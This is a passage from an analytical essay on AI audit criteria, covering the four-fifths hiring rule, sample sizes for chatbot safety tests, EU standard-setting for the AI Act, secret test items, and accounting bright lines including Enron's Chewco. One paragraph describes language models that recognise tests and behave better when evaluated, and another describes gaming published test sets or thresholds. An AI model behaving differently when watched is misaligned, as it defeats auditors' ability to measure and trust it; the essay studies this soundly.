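More groups make false failures more common, because the auditor compares the least selected group with the most selected one. With four groups of 50 applicants and identical true selection rates, at least one group would fall below the 0.8 ratio nearly nine times in ten.

The usual remedy is a significance test, which estimates how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, the auditor disregards differences that luck would produce more than 5% of the time. If the program selects 15 of 50 applicants from one group and 11 of 50 from the other, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. The employer would still pass the significance test, because luck would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time.

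With large samples, the reverse can happen. If the program selects 3,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 2,800 of 10,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time. The difference is almost certainly real, but small. The four-fifths rule measures the size of a difference and the significance test measures the strength of the evidence for it, so neither can replace the other.

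If a criterion failed employers only for statistically significant differences, small employers would pass more easily. With 50 applicants per group, the test would detect the program with the true ratio of 0.70 only about 18% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 370 applicants per group, or about 860 if the true ratio were exactly 0.8. An employer that could choose the audit period would also have a reason to choose a short one, with fewer applicants.

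Guarded acceptance has the opposite effect. With selection rates around 30%, 50 applicants per group and a guard band of two standard errors, an employer would need an observed impact ratio of about 1.47 to pass. The ratio can't exceed 1, so no such employer could pass, however fair its program. Passing becomes possible only from about 375 applicants per group, and then only with a ratio of 1.

A criterion based on the impact ratio therefore needs a minimum sample size and instructions for employers that fall short of it. These employers could combine several years of data, or the developer could combine data from all the employers that use the program. The auditor could also run the program on a large set of test applications. Each option changes what the audit measures. Pooled data could hide one employer's bad year, and test applications may differ from those the employer receives.

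False alarms matter less if a low ratio leads to further examination instead of a final result. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must show that it is job-related. JCGM describes similar testing for a banned growth hormone in farm animals, where a high reading in the screening test leads to a confirmation test. A drafter who uses the 0.8 figure as the pass mark is treating a screening threshold as the final result.

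The rule's legal position is also changing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

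*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the statute would still let applicants sue over procedures that disadvantage a group without good reason. Employers would lose the accepted method of showing that a procedure is justified. In Kaplow's terms, they would keep the broad duty without the precise rule. Private audit criteria can still use 0.8, but their drafters should write the number into the criterion and justify it instead of citing a federal rule that may soon be gone.

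### Tests of AI models

Tests of AI systems have the same sampling problem. Suppose a criterion lets a chatbot comply with at most 5% of harmful requests, and the chatbot complies with 9 of 200 test requests (4.5%). The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above the limit.

Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system passes all of *n* tests, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a thousand requests therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. Two hundred requests that reword the same 20 contain less information than 200 different ones, and perhaps not much more than the original 20.

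Sampling error is easy to calculate, but a more basic difficulty is that JCGM's method applies to a single quantity with essentially one true value. The air at a given spot in a refrigerator has a temperature, but a chatbot has no single rate of complying with harmful requests, because the rate depends on who is asking and how. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A chatbot that meets a 5% limit for one attempt can therefore far exceed it over 50. The criterion has to specify the number of attempts, the method of choosing requests and the tools available to the model, or auditors will measure different things.

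Staufer and colleagues write that the apparent results of AI evaluations can depend heavily on framing and design. They examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 and scored how fully each described its context, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (comprehensively). The reports averaged 1.15 for the evaluation procedure but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only some reports gave details of the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that justified having no outside review could get full marks for that item.

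Access and resources matter most when the criterion sets an upper limit on a dangerous ability. If a model fails to break into a test network, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools and too little time. Weak testing always biases the result towards a pass. A guard band based on sampling error does not account for this bias, because JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every systematic error it knows of.

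A model that can tell when it is being tested creates another systematic error. Test requests may be tidier than real ones or involve fictional companies and people, and some language models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. If it behaves better when it does, a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong number. Volkswagen deliberately designed its software to recognise tests, but a model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Auditors can draw their test requests from records of real use and compare the model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its ordinary work, though neither method is conclusive.

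An audit result can also become outdated, because the developer may later retrain the model, change the instructions it runs on or connect it to new tools. Staufer and colleagues recommend that a report list its "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which readers should no longer rely on it. Their examples are substantial fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), changes to the system's components, and changes in where or how people use the system.

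A rule that a certificate lapses after a "substantial" change is vague, and a developer will often prefer to think that its latest change was minor. The certificate could instead name the exact version and configuration and lapse when either changes. That is clear but expensive for a company that updates its model every week. A compromise would be to rerun an automated set of tests after every update and require a new audit if any result moved by more than a stated amount. This would miss changes that the tests don't cover, so the certificate should also have an end date.

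### One verdict or a set of grades

ForHumanity's preference for binary results has some good practical reasons, even though much of what an auditor measures comes in degrees. If an auditor wrongly calls a company compliant, a court can establish that the statement was false, which would be much harder with a score of 7 out of 10. Under Carrier's 2019 plan, companies that passed could license a logo for their packaging, and shoppers who see a logo don't have to know what a good score would be. Refusing partial certification also prevents a company from advertising the criteria it met without mentioning the ones it failed.

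Many decisions that follow an audit are binary, such as whether a hospital buys a program or a regulator allows it on the market. If the auditor reports only a score, each buyer has to choose a pass mark, and many buyers will know less than the criteria's drafters did. Credit ratings, for example, have about twenty grades, but many investment funds refuse to hold anything below "investment grade".

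The main drawback of a binary result is that it loses information. Hiring programs with impact ratios of 0.81 and 1.00 both pass, while one with 0.79 fails, even though it is nearly the same as the program with 0.81. Readers also can't see whether a company is improving. One that raises its ratio from 0.40 to 0.75 in a year has done a great deal for its applicants but still fails.

A pass mark also gives companies a reason to stop improving once they reach it, because going further costs money and earns nothing. Results then cluster near the limit, which makes the verdicts less reliable. JCGM points out that wrong decisions are rare when few items are close to the limit. If every restaurant owner set the refrigerator to exactly the 5 °C limit to save electricity, the thermometer's error would determine who passed, whereas most readings would be decisive if the temperatures varied widely.

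Gursoy and Kakadiaris designed their system cards to keep the information that a single verdict would lose. A card shows the 56 criteria as coloured arcs on four circles, from red for the worst result to green for the best, and each criterion has either two possible grades or five. They object to a single verdict that ignores a system's context, but drafters could still set a pass mark for one use, such as hiring in a particular country.

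The cards don't weight their criteria, so missing liability insurance and a human rights violation each appear as one red arc. An average would be worse, because a company could offset the violation with good paperwork. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also leave detailed grading standards to future work, and they say that a suitable way to assess some criteria, such as insurance for AI systems, may not exist yet.

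Maturity levels are another kind of grade, typically running from 1, for an organisation that improvises, to 5, for one that measures its processes and keeps improving them. They show managers what to improve next, which a bare "fail" doesn't. But they grade processes, so a company can reach a high level and still sell a harmful product. Other grades describe the audit itself. Financial auditors can choose among several types of opinion, and some proposals for auditing frontier AI companies would grade how deeply the auditor investigates.

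Extra grades don't remove borderline cases. A scale with five grades has four boundaries where a binary criterion has one, and auditors can disagree at each. Under ILAC's four-result rule, a restaurant refrigerator at 4.5 °C is on the border between a pass and a conditional pass, and the restaurant will contest a conditional pass if customers avoid places that have one.

An auditor can publish the measurement along with the pass-or-fail verdict. The report on a hiring program might read: "Compliant. Impact ratio 0.86, from 1,200 applicants per group; limit 0.80, simple acceptance." Laboratories already name the decision rule (here, simple acceptance) when they declare a pass or a fail, and they report the uncertainty when it affects the result. A regulator can then act on the verdict, and a buyer who wants a larger margin can choose a program with a ratio of 0.95. If enough buyers looked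 at the ratio, companies would also have a reason to improve beyond the limit.

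## Who writes the criteria and who may read them

Two of the six properties for AI audit criteria, consensus and openness, concern how people write and publish a criterion. In the sample report, for example, somebody chose the limit of 0.80. Employers might have preferred 0.70 and a civil rights group 0.90, and a job applicant can't tell whose preference prevailed unless the drafters explain how they reached the number.

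### What standards bodies mean by consensus

Standards bodies can reach consensus without unanimity. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, define consensus in their Guide 2 as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (as repeated in WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*). The drafters must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile them.

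Suppose a town committee wants to lower the limit for restaurant refrigerators from 5 °C to 4 °C. One cook who votes against the change cannot block it. But if the restaurant owners as a group keep objecting that their refrigerators can't reach 4 °C, the committee has no consensus, even if doctors and diners outnumber them. Someone has to judge whether opposition is "sustained" and which interests are "important", so consensus is closer to a broad duty than to a binary criterion.

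Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), a standard goes through six stages. Somebody proposes it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the responsible committee comments. A revised draft then goes out for enquiry, a wider round of comments and votes, before final approval and publication. National members can appeal against a committee's decision. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also hold a public enquiry, and then their national members take a formal vote.

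### ForHumanity's process

Individuals can take part in ForHumanity without being appointed by a national body. Under Carrier's 2019 plan, a staff member responsible for a subject such as bias or privacy looks for points of agreement and proposes a rule to the community. Members then consent or dissent. Their votes count equally, and they don't need technical expertise. The staff member tries to reduce dissent over time, and the board of directors sees what remains. Each quarter, the board makes the final decision on rules that have reached consensus.

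Anyone who joins ForHumanity can read the audit rules, comment on them word by word and suggest new ones. Comments are public, and members can seek support for their comments. ForHumanity decides which changes to make until it "locks" the audit. Its executive director can exclude participants, who may appeal.

Recording dissent is good practice because later readers can see which rules were controversial. But Guide 2's test for consensus is whether any important interest objects, while ForHumanity's vote counts whichever volunteers turned up. If 200 privacy lawyers and two small employers vote on a rule, 99% support could hide the opposition of every small employer present. Carrier promised a board diverse in ethnicity, gender and geography, but that doesn't guarantee seats for employers, job applicants or auditors. The board can also reject a rule that the community supports. ForHumanity's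 process is therefore better described as an open consultation that seeks consensus and ends in a board decision.

Carrier planned to fund ForHumanity through donations and licence fees, including fees from companies that pass the audit and want to use the logo. He contrasted this with credit rating agencies, which take money from the companies they rate. ForHumanity does not conduct the audits, so it cannot sell a passing result. But it would earn more if more companies passed, which gives it some reason to write easier criteria.

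### Europe's standards for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act has put the consensus process under much more pressure, because companies were waiting for the result. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring programs, and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

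According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023. It replaced that request in 2025, after the Act had become law. The two bodies had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts draft the standards, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.

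The European Commission describes how it judges the drafts in a reply to questions from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its checklist requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that other people can reproduce. These requirements are close to "unambiguous" and "measurable" on the list for AI audits. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

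The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard's overall objective and understanding of risk were too different from the Act's. International consensus on a standard therefore does not guarantee that it suits a particular law.

Drafting took much longer than planned. The table compares the planned and actual public enquiry dates of three CEN and CENELEC drafts, *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, using their catalogue entries.

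| Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry reached | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (18286) | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (18282) | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (18229-1) | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Forecast for 30 May 2027 |

The draft of CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went to enquiry in May 2026. Forecast publication dates can be too early or too late. The catalogue once listed 31 January 2027 as the forecast date for the quality management standard, which came out six months before then.

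That standard, EN 18286, is the first to gain legal effect under the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard mostly covers how a company manages its work, so a developer of hiring software could follow it and still have no agreed test for whether the software's recommendations are fair.

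Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. But the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which don't fill the gaps in the table.

### Speeding up consensus

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to publish the main standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft then had a positive result, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote and address any comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version.

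CEN and CENELEC called this a balance between speed and their principles of inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. The enquiry stayed open to everyone, and a negative result could still stop a draft. But consensus, as Guide 2 defines it, includes trying to reconcile opposing views, and the drafters postponed much of that until after publication. For example, a disability group might point out during the enquiry that a bias test ignores disabled applicants. If enough national members approve the draft anyway, companies can gain a presumption of conformity from a test with a known gap, and the group has to wait for the revision.

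Even so, the shortcut is unlikely to meet its target. The forecast dates for cybersecurity and logging both fall in 2027.

The EU responded to the delay by postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. In its preamble, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

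In practice, a committee with no legislative power influenced when a law would apply. Companies that want the duties to start later therefore have a reason to prolong the drafting, although the workload alone may explain the delay.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". The Commission had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Such specifications might arrive sooner, but without the broad agreement that standards bodies are supposed to secure.

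### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

The Commission answered by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, which is what Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know. Outsiders can't check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission also says that it has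 no official statistics and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The number of members a group has on a committee is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a committee has 100 experts, 45 of whom work for companies that pay them to attend every meeting. If the other 55 have less time and come to one meeting in four, company employees make up about three-quarters of the people at an average meeting.

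The committee's leadership is better evidence for the Commission's side. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on quality and risk management. The European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

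These organisations have modest budgets to cover standards in every field, not just AI. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for this work. The Commission concedes that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills still hold such groups back.

The main defence of industry's role in writing the criteria is that it is necessary, because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. This is a strong argument for including developers. Someone who has run a hiring program knows what its logs can record and what a proposed test would cost. But their employer benefits if the committee overestimates that cost, and other members may be unable to check the figure.

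The Commission also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI developer. That is a good reason not to ban such people, but they could still be required to disclose their employers and clients, so that others would know when to ask for a second estimate. The Commission says only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

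The current rules favour confidentiality. Under the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Participants are also supposed to keep working documents among themselves. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unionists edit to draw more people into the work, has to warn readers that all ongoing projects are confidential.

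The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, she nevertheless called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). It is unclear how much the Commission can demand, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In April, Anjinho (2026) had asked whether the Commission has any legal means of requiring more transparency from them. The rules may change, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

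### Free to read, open to comment, open to reuse

Openness can mean letting anyone read a criterion, comment on the draft, or copy and adapt the text. A criterion can be open in one of these ways and closed in the others.

| | Reading | Commenting | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity's audit rules | Anyone who joins | Any member, until ForHumanity locks the audit | Commercial use requires a licence |
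| European standard before enquiry | Participants only | Participants only | Copyright restrictions |
| European standard at enquiry | Interested parties, through national members | Interested parties, through national members | Copyright restrictions |
| Harmonised standard after citation | Anyone who requests it from the Commission | Too late for that version | Copyright restrictions |

The people who must comply with a criterion and the people it protects have the greatest need to read it. A rejected job applicant who can't read the test for bias can't tell whether the employer's certificate covers her complaint. Commenting matters most before publication, while the drafters can still change the text. Permission to reuse the criteria matters to an auditor who wants to build them into software, or to a charity that wants to publish them with plain-language explanations.

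Until recently, readers usually had to buy harmonised standards, even though these had legal effects. In 2016, the EU Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction, a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of some standards and went to court when it refused. The Court of Justice decided in their favour on 5 March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). It held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because the rule of law requires free access to the law.

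The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard on request, but only once it has cited the standard in the Official Journal. Before that, compliance with the standard creates no presumption of conformity, so the Commission doesn't regard the text as law. It applies the same reasoning to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and says that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On this interpretation, anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission, but not the working papers that would show why it includes one requirement rather than another.

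This reading of a judgment about access to law is defensible, but it makes the ruling much less useful to people who want to influence the criteria. They can read and comment on the draft at the enquiry stage, after the experts have settled most of the text. Under the exceptional measures of 2025, the drafters may defer even those comments to the next version.

Free access also deprives standards bodies of the money they earn by selling their documents, so somebody else has to fund the work. ForHumanity partly avoids this problem by letting people read the rules for free and charging for commercial use. Auditors will probably pass the licence fee on to their clients, but job applicants don't have to pay it.

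### The case for secrecy

Publishing test requests can make an audit less accurate. Take the criterion that lets a chatbot comply with at most 5% of harmful requests, and suppose the auditor publishes the 200 test requests. The chatbot complies with 20% of harmful requests, but its developer trains it to refuse 150 of the published ones. It will then comply with about 10 of the remaining 50, which is 5% of the 200, so it has a roughly even chance of passing, although its behaviour towards requests outside the test may not have changed. This can happen without the developer cheating, because published tests can end up in training data that a company collects from the internet.

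Security is another reason for secrecy. A test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks may contain working methods for doing so. Attackers could also use a detailed list of what a model failed to do to learn which defences still work.

The US government chose to keep part of such a test secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which is responsible for electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

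The order is unclear about whether the threshold for which models the government should examine is also classified, and this kind of ambiguity causes auditors to disagree. The agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process to assess" the models' capabilities "and determine the threshold". If determining the threshold is part of that process, the threshold is probably classified too. If it is a separate task, the agencies could publish the number while keeping the tests secret. The order also allows them to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

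The order also calls for a voluntary framework, which it does not classify. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to the president to ask for the framework's publication. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller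 and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

The signatories also wrote that the framework contains the power to deny or restrict public access to AI models. That claim goes beyond the text of the order, which makes participation voluntary, though a company that sells to the government may find it hard to decline. Their point about smaller developers is more convincing, because the order has the agencies design the framework with AI developers, and the companies that take part will know what it requires long before their competitors do.

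The harm from a secret threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that is unsure can ask. If Congress later attached duties and fines to the same designation, a company could break a law whose limit it had no right to read. The reasoning behind the European judgment would then be hard to ignore, even though it has no legal force in the United States.

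### Public criteria with private test items

An AI audit could have a public criterion, limit, decision rule and method of choosing test items, along with a few examples, while an independent organisation keeps the actual items secret. Schools make a similar compromise when they publish the syllabus and pass mark but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam.

For the chatbot, everyone would know the 5% limit, which subjects the requests cover and how many attempts count. Only the auditor would know the 200 requests. The auditor could also run the published example requests and compare the results. If the chatbot complies with 1% of the published requests and 20% of the secret ones, the developer probably trained it on the published ones, or they were easier.

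A cyber test could work similarly. Announcing that a model is covered if it completes 60% of a set of simulated break-ins would give an attacker little help, as long as the break-ins stayed secret. But it would also tell developers the limit, and a developer that wanted to avoid the designation could train its model to score 59%. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to weigh giving developers fair notice against the risk that they will game the test.

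Test items are hard to keep private when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can record every request the auditor sends. A test set is then partly used up after one audit, and the auditor needs either a new set or a copy of the model to run elsewhere. New sets cost money and may be harder or easier than the old ones. Exam boards repeat some questions from year to year so that they can compare difficulty, but in an audit, the developer may have already seen the repeated questions.

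Secrecy also hides mistakes. If the auditor has wrongly labelled 30 of the 200 requests as harmful, a developer may fail for answering them properly and never find out why. An appeals panel could inspect the disputed items in confidence. The organisation that holds the items could also publish sets it no longer uses. To prove that nobody had altered a set after seeing a company's results, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the set before testing. A hash is a short code computed from the items, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

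### A permanent board

Someone has to keep replacing these test items, and the criteria also go out of date. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that current efforts produce inconsistent, static standards that quickly become outdated. They think that industry-led standards lack credibility, and that regulation often adapts poorly and becomes a fixed barrier. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to keep revising the standards and consulting the people affected. Their models for the board include bodies in aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting. Carrier had also compared ForHumanity's project with FASB, the American accounting standard-setter.

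Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for audits. A limit on how often a chatbot may comply with harmful requests is a standard for systems. Rules on how an auditor selects the requests, protects them and reports the result are standards for audits. The audit rules may well last longer, because a good procedure for guarding test items can remain useful through many generations of chatbots. The board could leave some limits to specialists in medicine or hiring and still make audits in those fields comparable.

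A permanent board could also rule on a new case within weeks, whereas JTC 21 has to wait for the next version of a standard. But it would have the same membership problem, since many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. The board could require members to disclose their employers and clients, and it could publish its reasons for rejecting objections. Its funding could come from a fee that every audited company pays whether it passes or fails, so the board would not earn more by making the criteria easier.

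## Financial reporting: numerical boundaries and professional judgement

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), one of the models for the proposed AI board, has written accounting rules for American companies since 1973. Its rules make up most of US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Well over a hundred countries instead require IFRS, the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB).

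Before FASB changes a rule, it publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone and discusses them in public meetings. Its seven members then decide by simple majority. Unlike an ISO committee, FASB can overrule sustained opposition. In 2004 it made companies count employees' stock options as an expense, although much of the technology industry objected.

FASB is a private body, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives FASB's rules legal force. The SEC presumes that a listed company's accounts are misleading if they depart from those rules on a point that matters to investors, even if a footnote explains the departure.

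Accounting rules determine what the accounts must show, such as whether a leased aircraft counts as an asset. Separate auditing standards determine how the auditor checks those accounts, for example by asking the bank to confirm a balance. An auditor can therefore do poor work on accounts that happen to be correct.

### How binary a financial audit is

ForHumanity modelled its binary audits on financial ones, but a financial auditor can choose among four opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. The choice among the other three depends on what went wrong and how widely it affects the accounts.

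| | Material, but limited to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If a shop chain overvalues the stock in one warehouse, the auditor can approve the accounts "except for" that figure. If a fire has destroyed most of the chain's records, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

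For companies listed in the United States, the result is closer to binary. The SEC generally accepts only clean opinions, so a company whose auditor objects to a figure has to correct it or persuade the auditor that it is acceptable. Readers of the final opinion don't see this negotiation.

Even a clean opinion allows for some errors. It gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level, because auditors test samples and a good forger can fool them. They also ignore errors below materiality, the size at which a mistake could reasonably affect the decisions of people using the accounts. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with $20 million in pre-tax profit, the threshold would be $1 million, so the auditor could overlook one $600,000 overstatement but not two, which total $1.2 million. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned auditors not to rely on the percentage alone,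 since a much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment.

Many figures in the accounts are also estimates. A bank that expects to lose between $8 million and $12 million on bad loans may be able to justify any number in that range. The auditor decides whether the bank's figure is reasonable. This is a judgement of degree, even though the final opinion is usually that the accounts are fairly presented.

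### Leases below 75% and 90%

FASB has often tried to limit such judgement with bright lines, which are numerical boundaries that decide a case. One of the best known was in FAS 13, its 1976 lease standard. A company that borrows money to buy a machine has to show the debt on its balance sheet, which may worry lenders, while a company that rents a machine for a month has no such debt. FAS 13 had to separate leases that were in effect purchases on credit from ordinary rentals.

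A company's lease of a machine counted as a purchase if it met any of four tests. Two were that the company would end up owning the machine and that it could buy the machine cheaply. The other two were numerical: the lease lasted at least 75% of the machine's useful life, and the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the machine's value.

Suppose a machine is worth $1,000,000 and should last ten years. A seven-year lease covers 70% of its life, so it stays below the first boundary. For the second, the accountant has to work out what the future rent is worth today. If the company pays rent *R* at the end of each year and the annual interest rate is *r*, the present value is

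*R* × [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁷] / *r*.

At 8% interest, this comes to 5.206 times the annual rent.

| Annual rent | Present value | Share of the machine's value | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $172,000 | $895,496 | 89.5% | None |
| $173,000 | $900,702 | 90.1% | $900,702 |

An extra $1,000 a year in rent puts $900,000 of debt on the balance sheet. If the company already had $1 million of debt and $1 million of equity (the owners' stake), its ratio of debt to equity would rise from 1.0 to 1.9. The company therefore had a reason to negotiate the rent down slightly, perhaps in return for paying more for maintenance, which didn't count towards the 90% threshold.

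A company could also adjust its estimates. At 9% interest, the present value of the $173,000 rent falls to $870,701, or 87% of the machine's value, so a company that justified the higher rate could keep the debt off its balance sheet without changing the contract. The machine's useful life was also an estimate, and a nine-year lease covers exactly 75% of a twelve-year life but less than 75% of a life of twelve and a half years.

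Closing such gaps took a lot of guidance. By 2003, the SEC counted 16 FASB statements and interpretations on leases, nine technical bulletins, and more than 30 Emerging Issues Task Force rulings.

The bright lines were only part of the problem. Companies also kept many leases off their balance sheets under the international standard, which had no percentages and instead classified leases by whether they covered the "major part" of an asset's life or "substantially all" of its value. Their accountants often treated the American percentages as a guide. In 2016 the IASB estimated that listed companies using either set of rules had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, more than 85% of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

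### Enron and the 3% test

Enron, an American energy company, used a different boundary to keep debt out of its accounts. It set up special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships created for a single job, such as holding an investment. Normally, a company has to include the debts of an entity it controls in its accounts. Under guidance from the early 1990s, it could leave out a special-purpose entity if independent investors controlled the entity and put up equity worth at least 3% of its assets, with that money truly at risk. The SEC's staff had said that more than 3% might be necessary in some cases, but accountants came to treat 3% as sufficient.

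In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in an investment partnership called JEDI without adding JEDI's debts to its own accounts. It arranged for a new entity, Chewco, to buy the partner's half for $383 million. A committee of Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, later traced the money.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bank loan that Enron guaranteed | $240 million |
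| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Equity, supposedly from independent investors | $11.5 million |

Chewco needed equity of 3% of $383 million, or $11.5 million, and its investors appeared to have put in exactly that. But they had borrowed most of it from Barclays, which required $6.6 million in cash as security, and that cash came from JEDI. At most $4.9 million ($11.5 million minus $6.6 million) was therefore at risk, which is 1.3% of $383 million. Chewco, which was run by an Enron employee, had therefore failed the 3% test.

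Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the following month. Including Chewco and JEDI in the accounts added $628 million of debt for 2000 alone and reduced that year's reported profit of $979 million by $91 million.

ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* attributes the Enron scandal to the lack of independence of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was partly checking its own advice and had a lot to lose by objecting. ForHumanity concedes that Enron and Andersen used the clarity of the rules to find loopholes, but argues that this was possible only because Andersen was not independent.

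Chewco partly supports this argument. The 3% test was clear enough to expose the arrangement, and an auditor determined to trace the investors' money might have found the $6.6 million. However, Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld the document about the cash. If so, even an independent auditor could have missed the money, and the audit failed because it lacked evidence as well as independence.

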